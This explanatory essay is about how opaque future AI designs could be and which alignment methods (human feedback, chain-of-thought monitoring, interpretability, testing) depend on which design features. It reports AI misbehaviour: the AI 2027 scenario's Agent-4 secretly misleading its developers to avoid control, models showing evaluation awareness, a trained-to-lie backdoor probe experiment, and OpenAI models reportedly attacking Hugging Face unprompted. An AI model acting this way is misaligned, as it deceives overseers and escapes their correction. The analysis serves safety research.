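LeCun also proposes a different target for training. A language model learns to predict the next token. In LeCun's design, an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and a second network tries to predict the list the encoder would produce for the hidden part. The system therefore doesn't have to predict details such as every leaf on a tree. But the encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same list for every video, so designers need a way to prevent this. One solution is to compute the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder and let gradient descent adjust only the original encoder.

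Assran and colleagues at Meta tried this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a predictor of the effects of actions. Given a picture of the goal, the system controlled arms in two laboratories where it had never trained. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

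This design counts as a new architecture compared with a language model. It predicts outcomes and uses their scores to guide its choice of action, and swapping layers in a Transformer that writes text would not produce such a system. It would still be recognizable, because control engineers have long used a model of a machine to plan its next move, MuZero plans with a learned model, and the networks inside V-JEPA 2 are themselves Transformers. Its behavior would be harder to explain, though. People could read the score that the cost module gave to a plan, but the predicted states would be unlabeled lists of numbers, and someone would have to work out what they represent.

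### Systems of many models

A successor might also be a group of models that work together, with shared memory and tools. Its design would then largely be how the parts are organized: which model does which job, what it can read, where it writes its results and who checks them. ASI-ARCH is a small system of this kind, with separate roles for proposing, testing and analysing, and one shared database.

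How a system is organized can matter even if its models stay the same. Koo and colleagues removed parts of HypoExplore one at a time, such as its memory of past hypotheses or the agents that analysed each result, and every reduced version levelled off well below the full system's 94.1%. When they changed only the rule for choosing which earlier design to build on, always choosing the most accurate one did worse than choosing at random.

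Language models have started to redesign such organizations too. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025), a coding agent rewrote its own program while the weights of its underlying language model stayed fixed. Among other changes, it gave itself better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

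None of this needs a new operation inside any model, but information could flow very differently from how it does in a single Transformer. Ten agents that can all write to one another have 90 one-way channels between them, and 1,000 agents have 999,000. Agents might also create new roles or change who reads what in the middle of a task, so an expert could classify every component and still have no fixed diagram of the whole system to study.

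Such a system might still be easier to inspect than one large network if its models communicate in ordinary text and keep a full record. Its designers could lose this advantage by letting the models exchange internal lists of numbers instead of words. That would extend latent reasoning from one model to the whole group, and people could no longer understand the models' messages by reading a complete log.

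## A familiar kind of system whose details no one understands

People might not understand a successor even if it is an ordinary Transformer that runs on ordinary chips and learns by gradient descent. They might not understand its trained weights, as is already usual with large models. Or they might not know its recipe, because AI systems wrote the code, chose the data and set the objective without anyone following the work. Until recently, someone at an AI company knew each part of the recipe, even if nobody understood the weights.

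### What people know about a present network

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of its algorithm, the procedure it follows as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. For example, someone may know that a program alphabetizes names by swapping neighbouring names until none are out of order, but not know which lines of code do the swapping. Someone who knows both may still not know that a faulty memory chip changed a letter during one run.

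An AI company works with two programs, one that trains the network and one that runs the finished network. People know very different things about them:

| | Program that trains the network | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Engineers can state it: gradient descent on a chosen objective. | For most tasks, nobody can state the procedure that leads from the question to the answer. |
| Realization | Engineers can find the lines of code that carry out each step. | The code that applies the weights is short, but people rarely know which weights do which part of the work. |
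| Particular run | Logs record the loss, the order of the data and most hardware failures. | Engineers can record every intermediate number and repeat the run. |

Someone who read a complete record of a model's run might still not know what procedure the recorded steps carry out. Reading it would also take far longer than a lifetime. A model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, and reading one result a second would take about 500 years.

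### A small network that researchers worked out

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a nearly complete explanation of a trained network. They trained a single-layer Transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. It first memorized these and failed on the rest, then started to get the rest right much later in training.

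The method it had learned resembles reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of 30°. To add 9 and 5, turn the hand by 270° and then by 150°. The total is 420°, which points at 2. The network has no hand to turn, but it can compute the sine and cosine of each angle and combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

It then scores each candidate answer by subtracting the candidate's angle from the total angle and taking the cosine. In the clock example, 2 scores cos 360° = 1, 3 scores cos 330° = 0.87, and 8 scores cos 180° = −1, so it picks 2.

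With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings. On a circle where each step is 35 times as large, that same wrong answer scores −0.37. The network adds up the scores from its circles, and the right answer has a clearly higher total than any other.

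Nobody programmed the trigonometry into the network. Nanda and colleagues found the waves in its weights and intermediate numbers, and they checked their account by removing frequencies. The network failed when they removed the few it relied on but still worked when they removed the others. In Creel's terms, they knew both the algorithm and its realization. They could also test the network on every input it would ever receive.

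Very few networks allow this. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and most of what it does has no textbook formula for researchers to look for. Even with modular addition, knowing how a network was built and trained didn't tell researchers which algorithm it would learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on the same kind of problem and found that modest changes to the architecture and training settings led some of them to learn a different algorithm.

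### How much researchers can explain in large models

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI systems' opaque reasoning, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later conceded the point (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*).

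One obstacle is that a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three topics: tea, tennis and taxes. It can give each topic a direction, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). As long as one topic comes up at a time, later layers can tell which it is. But someone who watches only the first neuron will see it react to all three. Researchers call representing more topics than there are neurons superposition. To deal with it, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the layer's numbers as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. In the example, it would ideally recover the three topics.

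Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% or less of Sonnet's features. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

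A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces those steps with diagrams called attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are features active on that prompt, and its arrows show how much one feature contributes to another. To draw a graph, the researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute that imitates it, so they have to check their conclusions on the model itself.

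For example, they looked at how a model completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and had not just memorized an association between Dallas and Austin.

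They also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. So a model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong even for a simple sum, and an AI system that understands other things well does not necessarily understand itself.

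The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of tens of words. If a 30-word prompt takes three hours and the effort grows in proportion, a 100,000-word record of an agent's work would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Newer tools may be faster.

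Amodei also describes a more practical test, in which one group of researchers deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other groups had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that partial understanding can help to find a real problem, but not that the tools would reveal an unplanted flaw in a model that researchers hadn't been told to suspect.

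Some of the strongest evidence for doubting these tools comes from people who build them. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler method in which researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to labelled examples. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The probe's success suggests that people can sometimes read one useful fact from a model without explaining the rest, but only if they know what they are looking for and have examples of it.

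### Two views of the same gap

Amodei and his critics agree that nobody understands current models well. He calls this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", but he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

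Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would be catastrophic, are fans of interpretability research but expect much less from it. They guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it would need to be. Their standard is how well engineers understood Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Those engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence the effect of changing it. Interpretability researchers can usually say only that a number in a model is related to some concept.

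Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research lab, investigated this error in a model with 8 billion weights. Some of the strongest internal activity was related to dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 when read as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

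Part of this disagreement comes from different standards. Amodei wants something like a medical scan, which can reveal a disease even though nobody can explain most of what the brain does. Yudkowsky and Soares want the kind of knowledge engineers have of a machine they built, because they think an AI smarter than its designers will find strategies the designers never considered. A scan could meet Amodei's standard and still fall far short of theirs.

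The rest of the disagreement is about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think each new generation of models is so much more complex that interpretability is unlikely to catch up at its present pace. Amodei shares the worry, and he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before his own estimate for the scan. Neither side derives its numbers from data. The 3% comes closest to a measurement, but it depends on a guess about how many features there are.

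The trained weights of large models are already unrecognizable if recognizing them means being able to explain them. A forecast that no one will understand a successor's details is therefore informative only if it specifies how much worse our understanding will get. For instance, a forecaster could make the testable prediction that, with the same tools and the same number of hours, researchers will get a satisfying graph for 5% of a successor's prompts instead of 25%. She could also test whether people who have studied a successor for a month are worse at predicting its behavior in a new situation than they are with present models, as she expects.

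### Whether anyone has read the recipe

It would be a bigger change if no one understood how the system was trained. Suppose a company trains a model on arithmetic, using a program that rewards correct answers. An AI system rewrites this program to make it faster, and the new version accepts any answer that contains the right number. A model can now get full marks on most problems by listing every number from 1 to 1,000. The documentation still describes the objective as rewarding correct answers, so everyone who relies on it is wrong about what the model is learning to do.

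Someone who read the code could find this mistake in a few minutes. Unread code is opaque only in the weaker sense of Humphreys's definition, in which a person happens not to know something at a given time. Trained weights are different, because a person can inspect them and still learn almost nothing. But the code's readability helps little if AI systems write it faster than people can read it.

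Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. This figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in files that software generated automatically. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows whether anyone read the code or how much of it belongs to a training recipe, since a company's codebase also contains websites, billing systems and internal tools.

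Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's impression. The automated reviewer might make the code safer than human review alone did, but that wouldn't make the staff better informed about it.

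The best data on what happens to code review come from a mid-sized business software firm that doesn't develop frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) studied 802 developers there. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer had told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. The developers roughly reached the target in April 2026, by which time the firm labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

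The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests before the change and the 310 that would have replaced them:

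| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

By this rough calculation, people reviewed more code than before and commented on more of it, but the amount of code that no one had looked at, except perhaps its author, grew fastest. The median reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

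These silent approvals fit the warning that reviewers are becoming rubber stamps, but they don't prove it, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. The researchers also found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, and drew slightly more comments. Reversed changes did not become more common as a share of the total, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also didn't test whether anybody understood the code.

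Other evidence suggests that reviewers' attention has become uneven. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both findings could be true if reviewers spend longer on the changes they examine and let the rest through.

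*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares open-source AI projects from 224 organizations in early 2024 and in the period up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end than at the start. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. These figures suggest that people wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

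People reviewed the smallest share of changes from accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of them. That share was about half in early 2024 and later dropped below 30%. These projects may differ a lot from the private work of AI companies, and a comment is only a rough sign of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore and that colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research driven by models.

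Many reviewers get help from the same technology that produces the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. This could leave them better informed than they would have been alone, or it could mean that they know only what the AI's summary contains. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

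Nobody has measured whether the people responsible for a recipe can explain it, which is what matters most here. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with an oral examination. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible at short notice. Those people could use AI to find and display the work but not to produce answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until they understood it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, since 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. With a failure rate of 5%, that would take 90 audits.

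To pass the proposed audits, staff would need to thoroughly understand the architecture, the design decisions and what the software does, but they would not have to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry already knows. Nobody has piloted these audits at a frontier company, so it is unclear how many projects would pass today.

Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work too difficult for experts to understand. If so, the recipe of an early successor could become opaque even if it contained no strange ideas, because nobody had time to study its many ordinary changes.

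### A design that only its AI author understands

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more extreme case. An AI system called Agent-4 does most of the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and is secretly working against the company. Agent-4's next task is to design its successor, Agent-5, which is "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved". People can barely follow the research. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 but cannot explain Agent-4's weights from the bottom up.

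In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5. Agent-4 first runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks until it has a theory of how they work. It uses the theory to write more efficient algorithms that do the same jobs. It then works out which of its techniques still succeed on larger networks and applies them to its own weights. The result is partly a neural network and partly a conventional program, with many of the weights rewritten in "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code".

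Agent-5 is therefore more readable than any present language model, at least to Agent-4. People still don't understand it, for reasons that have little to do with the kind of design it is. The code is very long. If it ran to 100 million lines, a person reviewing 400 lines an hour would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, to read it once. Agent-4 also misleads people who ask it for help. It claims that the research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations, because people who understood its discoveries might use them to control it. Weaker AI systems can read most of the research, understand some of it and flag some of the lies, but the company ignores their warnings.

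The scenario also gives a reason an AI system might choose a design it understands. Gradient descent makes small changes that each help a little, so it can get stuck with a poor method when a much better one would require changing many things at once. For example, language models are far worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator. A designer who understood the weights could replace the model's arithmetic with an exact procedure built into the network, and perhaps do the same for other skills.

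This argument is strongest for skills that have a short general method, as in the modular-addition network. But a language model also learns many facts that no general method can supply, and a program that contained them all could be about as long as the weights it replaced. The scenario's central step, rewriting a large model as code, is also far beyond anything researchers have published. Kokotajlo and colleagues present the story as one concrete possibility among many that they explored, so it illustrates how an author could understand a design that its audience cannot, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

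### Designs made to be readable

In the scenario, the company's safety team proposes going back to Agent-3 instead and having it design a transparent successor, even if that successor is less capable. Researchers have already made a small start on transparent networks.

In an ordinary network, each neuron can connect to thousands of others, so a single calculation may be spread over a large part of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small Transformers in which almost all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The parts needed for a simple task were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that did the task equally well.

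In one task the network had to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could follow the whole method. One neuron responded to quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single from double. An attention step then used the first signal to find the opening mark and copied the second to the end of the text, where the network chose the matching mark. This network had trained on real code, and the explanation of its method is close to the level that Nanda and colleagues reached for modular addition.

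Gao and colleagues estimated, however, that such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of similar ability. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million, the readable version would cost at least $10 billion, and no company is likely to pay that for readability alone. Automated researchers might find a cheaper method, or they might conclude that tangled weights are more efficient, in which case each company would have to decide how much performance to give up for readability.

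Automated interpretability would put more labour into explaining the network without changing it. Describing a billion features at one minute each would take a person more than 8,000 years of full-time work, so researchers already give an AI system the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe what they have in common. They can test the description by having another model use it to predict where else the feature will be active. *AI 2027* argues that cheap AI labour would benefit interpretability more than most fields, because interpretability depends more on careful thought than on large amounts of computing.

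That test catches many careless descriptions but would be less reliable against dishonest ones. A description that is right 99% of the time and omits the one situation that matters would still get a high score. People could use several AI systems from different developers, or check a random sample themselves, but neither would help much if the omitted situation almost never came up.

The recipe might also become easier to read. Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. Its staff don't fully agree, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, and the company expects it to be better within a year. AI systems could also write the documentation that human engineers tend to put off. Whether they do depends on what their developers reward. If a company measures only how quickly its next model improves,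 explaining the design clearly to human readers just takes time away from that goal. But if the company can't release a model until its staff have explained the design to an auditor, an AI researcher that writes clearly is more useful than one that only works fast.

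## Which alignment methods depend on which parts of the design

People can train a system they can't explain. For example, a rater who compares two answers needs to understand the answers but not the network that produced them. But every alignment method depends on some property of the system. If a successor lacks that property, the method may fail even if the successor's design is easy to understand.

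### What each method assumes

Training on human feedback depends on people being able to judge the system's behaviour. In the usual version, raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second network learns to score answers to match their choices. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). An answer that 73% of raters prefer ends up about one point ahead, and training pushes the model towards answers like it. Raters might compare two mathematical proofs, one of which contains a mistake that nobody can spot. If they split evenly, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing about correctness. If the flawed proof is better written and 73% prefer it, the model learns to write flawed proofs. The method also needs a learning algorithm that can turn a score into a change in behaviour, but it doesn't need access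 to the network's internals.

Companies also train models to fit a written description of a good character. This character training assumes that the model already has concepts such as honesty, which present models learn from human text. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, contrasted this with evolution in a talk in December 2025. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but the animals had no concept of reproductive fitness, so they could not come to want it. A language model does have concepts of good and bad behaviour, and training can build on them. He also mentioned experiments in which a model trained to write bad code began to act like a bad character more generally. Because of these same concepts, a developer who rewards the wrong thing can make a model behave badly in other ways too.

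Reading the chain of thought works only if the model does its important reasoning in text. Current models have to do this on hard problems, because a Transformer with 100 layers can do only 100 successive steps of processing before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* imagines a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing. The model would have to write down its progress about ten times, and a reader could notice each time. The text also has to be legible and cover the reasoning that led to the action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes to track both by having another language model grade the text.

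Interpretability tools work only if researchers can read the system's internal numbers, and some also require changing them. The Dallas experiment worked because Anthropic's researchers could replace the Texas features and let the rest of the model run as before. The numbers also have to keep the same meaning over time. A probe that detects harmful requests today may be useless next month if the model has reorganized its features.

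Testing before release assumes that a company can freeze the system, run as many copies as it needs, and expect the released copies to behave like the tested ones. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A failure rate below 0.1% could still mean up to 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way in a test as in real use, which is already doubtful. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, shortly before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest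 setting. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Formal proof requires an exact description of what the system does and what it must never do. For example, if a device computes 2a − b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, anyone can prove without testing that the output never exceeds 2. Engineers can also write down a language model's computation, although it is enormous. But nobody knows how to write "does not mislead the user" as a formula, so proofs play almost no part in aligning present models. If someone solved that problem, people might not need to understand the design, because AI systems could write a proof millions of lines long and a short, trusted program could check it.

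The table sets these assumptions against the four readings of "unrecognizable". In each column, one thing differs from present models and the rest stays the same.

| Method | New substrate | New learning algorithm | New architecture | Familiar system, unexplained details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Works if people can still train the system | Works if the algorithm can learn from ratings | Works if people can judge the output | Works, as it does today |
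| Character training | Works | Works if the system still learns from human text | Works if the system still learns from human text | Works, but nobody can fully check the result |
| Reading the chain of thought | Works | Works if training keeps the text readable and complete | Fails if reasoning moves into internal states | Works, but the text can omit things |
| Interpretability | Harder if people can't measure every state | Works if the weights stay fixed | Some tools transfer, others need redesign | Works in part, as it does today |
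| Testing before release | Harder without exact copies and repeatable runs | Works if learning stops at release | Works | Works for situations like the tests |
| Formal proof | Has to allow for hardware errors | Has to cover every later change if learning continues | Needs a new proof | Possible in principle, if someone can state the property |

Most of the conditions under "New learning algorithm" concern changes that could accompany a new rule for setting weights, not the rule itself.

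The last column describes today's large models and assumes that someone still understands the recipe. If nobody does, human feedback and character training become less reliable too, because people can't be sure that the code rewards what they intended.

### Transformer tools on other architectures

Researchers have directly tested whether interpretability methods depend on the architecture, which is possible because some language models don't use attention. Mamba and RWKV, for example, are recurrent networks. Like DeltaNet, they carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, called the state, which they update at every token.

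Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried several Transformer tools on these models. One was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal numbers as it runs. They used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They averaged the internal numbers over answers that showed a behaviour, then subtracted the average over answers that showed the opposite to get the list. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 20 points in a Transformer of similar size trained on the same text. In both models, it had little effect on some behaviours, including flattering the user.

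Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent networks by changing their state, which a Transformer doesn't have. After one such change, an RWKV model responded in French to an English request for a story about dogs. Steering both the state and the ordinary internal numbers worked only slightly better than steering either alone, perhaps because changing the ordinary numbers already alters the state.

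A more safety-relevant experiment tested whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. The researchers trained copies of each model to answer falsely when the prompt contained the name Bob and truthfully when it contained Alice. They fitted probes to easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. The score below is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The anomaly detector instead had to detect from the model's internal numbers when a hard question involved Bob.

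| Method used to fit the probe | Probe, Mamba | Probe, Transformer | Anomaly detector, Mamba | Anomaly detector, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely by subject. With the simpler method, the Mamba probe scored 0.98 on judging the sentiment of a text and 0.49 on modular addition. The low score may be due to the model rather than the probe. The model itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular addition when it was supposed to tell the truth, and a probe can't read out an answer that the network never worked out.

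Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools "largely work 'out-of-the-box'", but they did not test tools that trace how a network computes something step by step. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) examined one such computation, called induction. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, induction makes "Dalloway" more likely as the next word. The mechanism had the same overall structure in Mamba as in Transformers, except that Mamba often writes the information about a token into its state one position late, when it reads the following token. A researcher who looked for that information where a Transformer keeps it would often look in the wrong place.

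More recent work still treats the state as the difficult part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists open questions about recurrent models, including how they store and update information in the state and how researchers can trace cause and effect through successive updates. It also notes that circuit analysis began with image networks and that the methods later developed for Transformers don't carry over directly to those networks.

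*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) adapts a newer Transformer tool, the Jacobian lens, to recurrent models. The lens finds internal patterns likely to affect what the model will say later. The study includes questions with a hidden intermediate step, like the one about Dallas. To change that step in a Transformer, the researchers edited only the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In recurrent models, they edited the state as well. The tool transferred only after people had worked out where else the new architecture keeps information.

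A hybrid model needs both kinds of tool. In Qwen3.5, a tool that reads attention patterns would cover only the one layer in four that uses full attention. Diffusion language models start with blank or scrambled text and fill in many positions at once over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. A probe could still read the internal numbers in any round, but someone tracing an answer would have to follow it across rounds as well as layers. If such a model revised its written reasoning and its answer together, a reader couldn't assume that the reasoning came first.

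### Whether different networks learn the same things

Tools would transfer more easily if different networks tended to learn the same features, an idea interpretability researchers call the universality hypothesis. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broad version, in which even text models and image models come to represent the world in similar ways.

Wang, Ge and colleagues tested a narrower version on Pythia, a Transformer with 160 million parameters, and a Mamba model with 130 million. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 24,576 features from each layer of both models, then ran the models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely, with a correlation of 1 being a perfect match.

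| What they compared with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |

Most of the mismatch also appeared in a comparison of a model with itself, so that part came from the autoencoders. Changing the architecture lowered the similarity score by only about 0.02 more than changing the random initialization did. This comparison may slightly overstate Mamba's similarity to Pythia. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search for a best match covered 589,824 features in Mamba and only 294,912 in the second Pythia.

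The closest matches were the least interesting for alignment. Features with a correlation near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, although they also matched less well between the two Pythias. A feature for deception would presumably be complex.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) compared the same Mamba model with a smaller Pythia over 10 million tokens. He measured the overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two features, and 99.98% of Mamba's features scored near the top of the range. He calls this preliminary support for universality. The result is hard to reconcile with the wide spread that Wang, Ge and colleagues found, so the choice of measure may explain part of the difference.

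There are good reasons to doubt that this would hold for a stranger successor. Pythia and the Mamba model learned from the same collection of human text, so their similarity could come from the data, and we can infer little from it about a system that never saw human text. The modular-addition networks are another reason for doubt, since some of them learned a different algorithm for the same problem. Even with complete convergence, we wouldn't know the system's motives, because two networks could have exactly the same concept of honesty and only one of them might act honestly.

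### The chain of thought in GPT-6 Astra

A company can weaken an alignment method without adopting an exotic design. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, for example, lets people check its reasoning for an intention to misbehave, but developers could lose this ability by changing the rewards used in training or by adopting latent reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls it "a new and fragile opportunity". Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, including Pachocki, put their names to the paper.

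*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) states that for chain-of-thought monitoring to support a safety argument, the most advanced systems "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought". If they don't, developers might train another model to translate the systems' internal reasoning into text.

The method has already proved useful. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*).

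OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is an ordinary next model in a company's line, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that AI systems did most of the design work.

OpenAI measured monitorability by giving Astra a task and asking a monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. OpenAI gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. The monitor's score depends on how often it detects the behaviour and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. If the score is the product of these two rates, a monitor that detects the behaviour in 80% of the cases where it occurs and correctly reports its absence in 90% of the rest scores 0.72.

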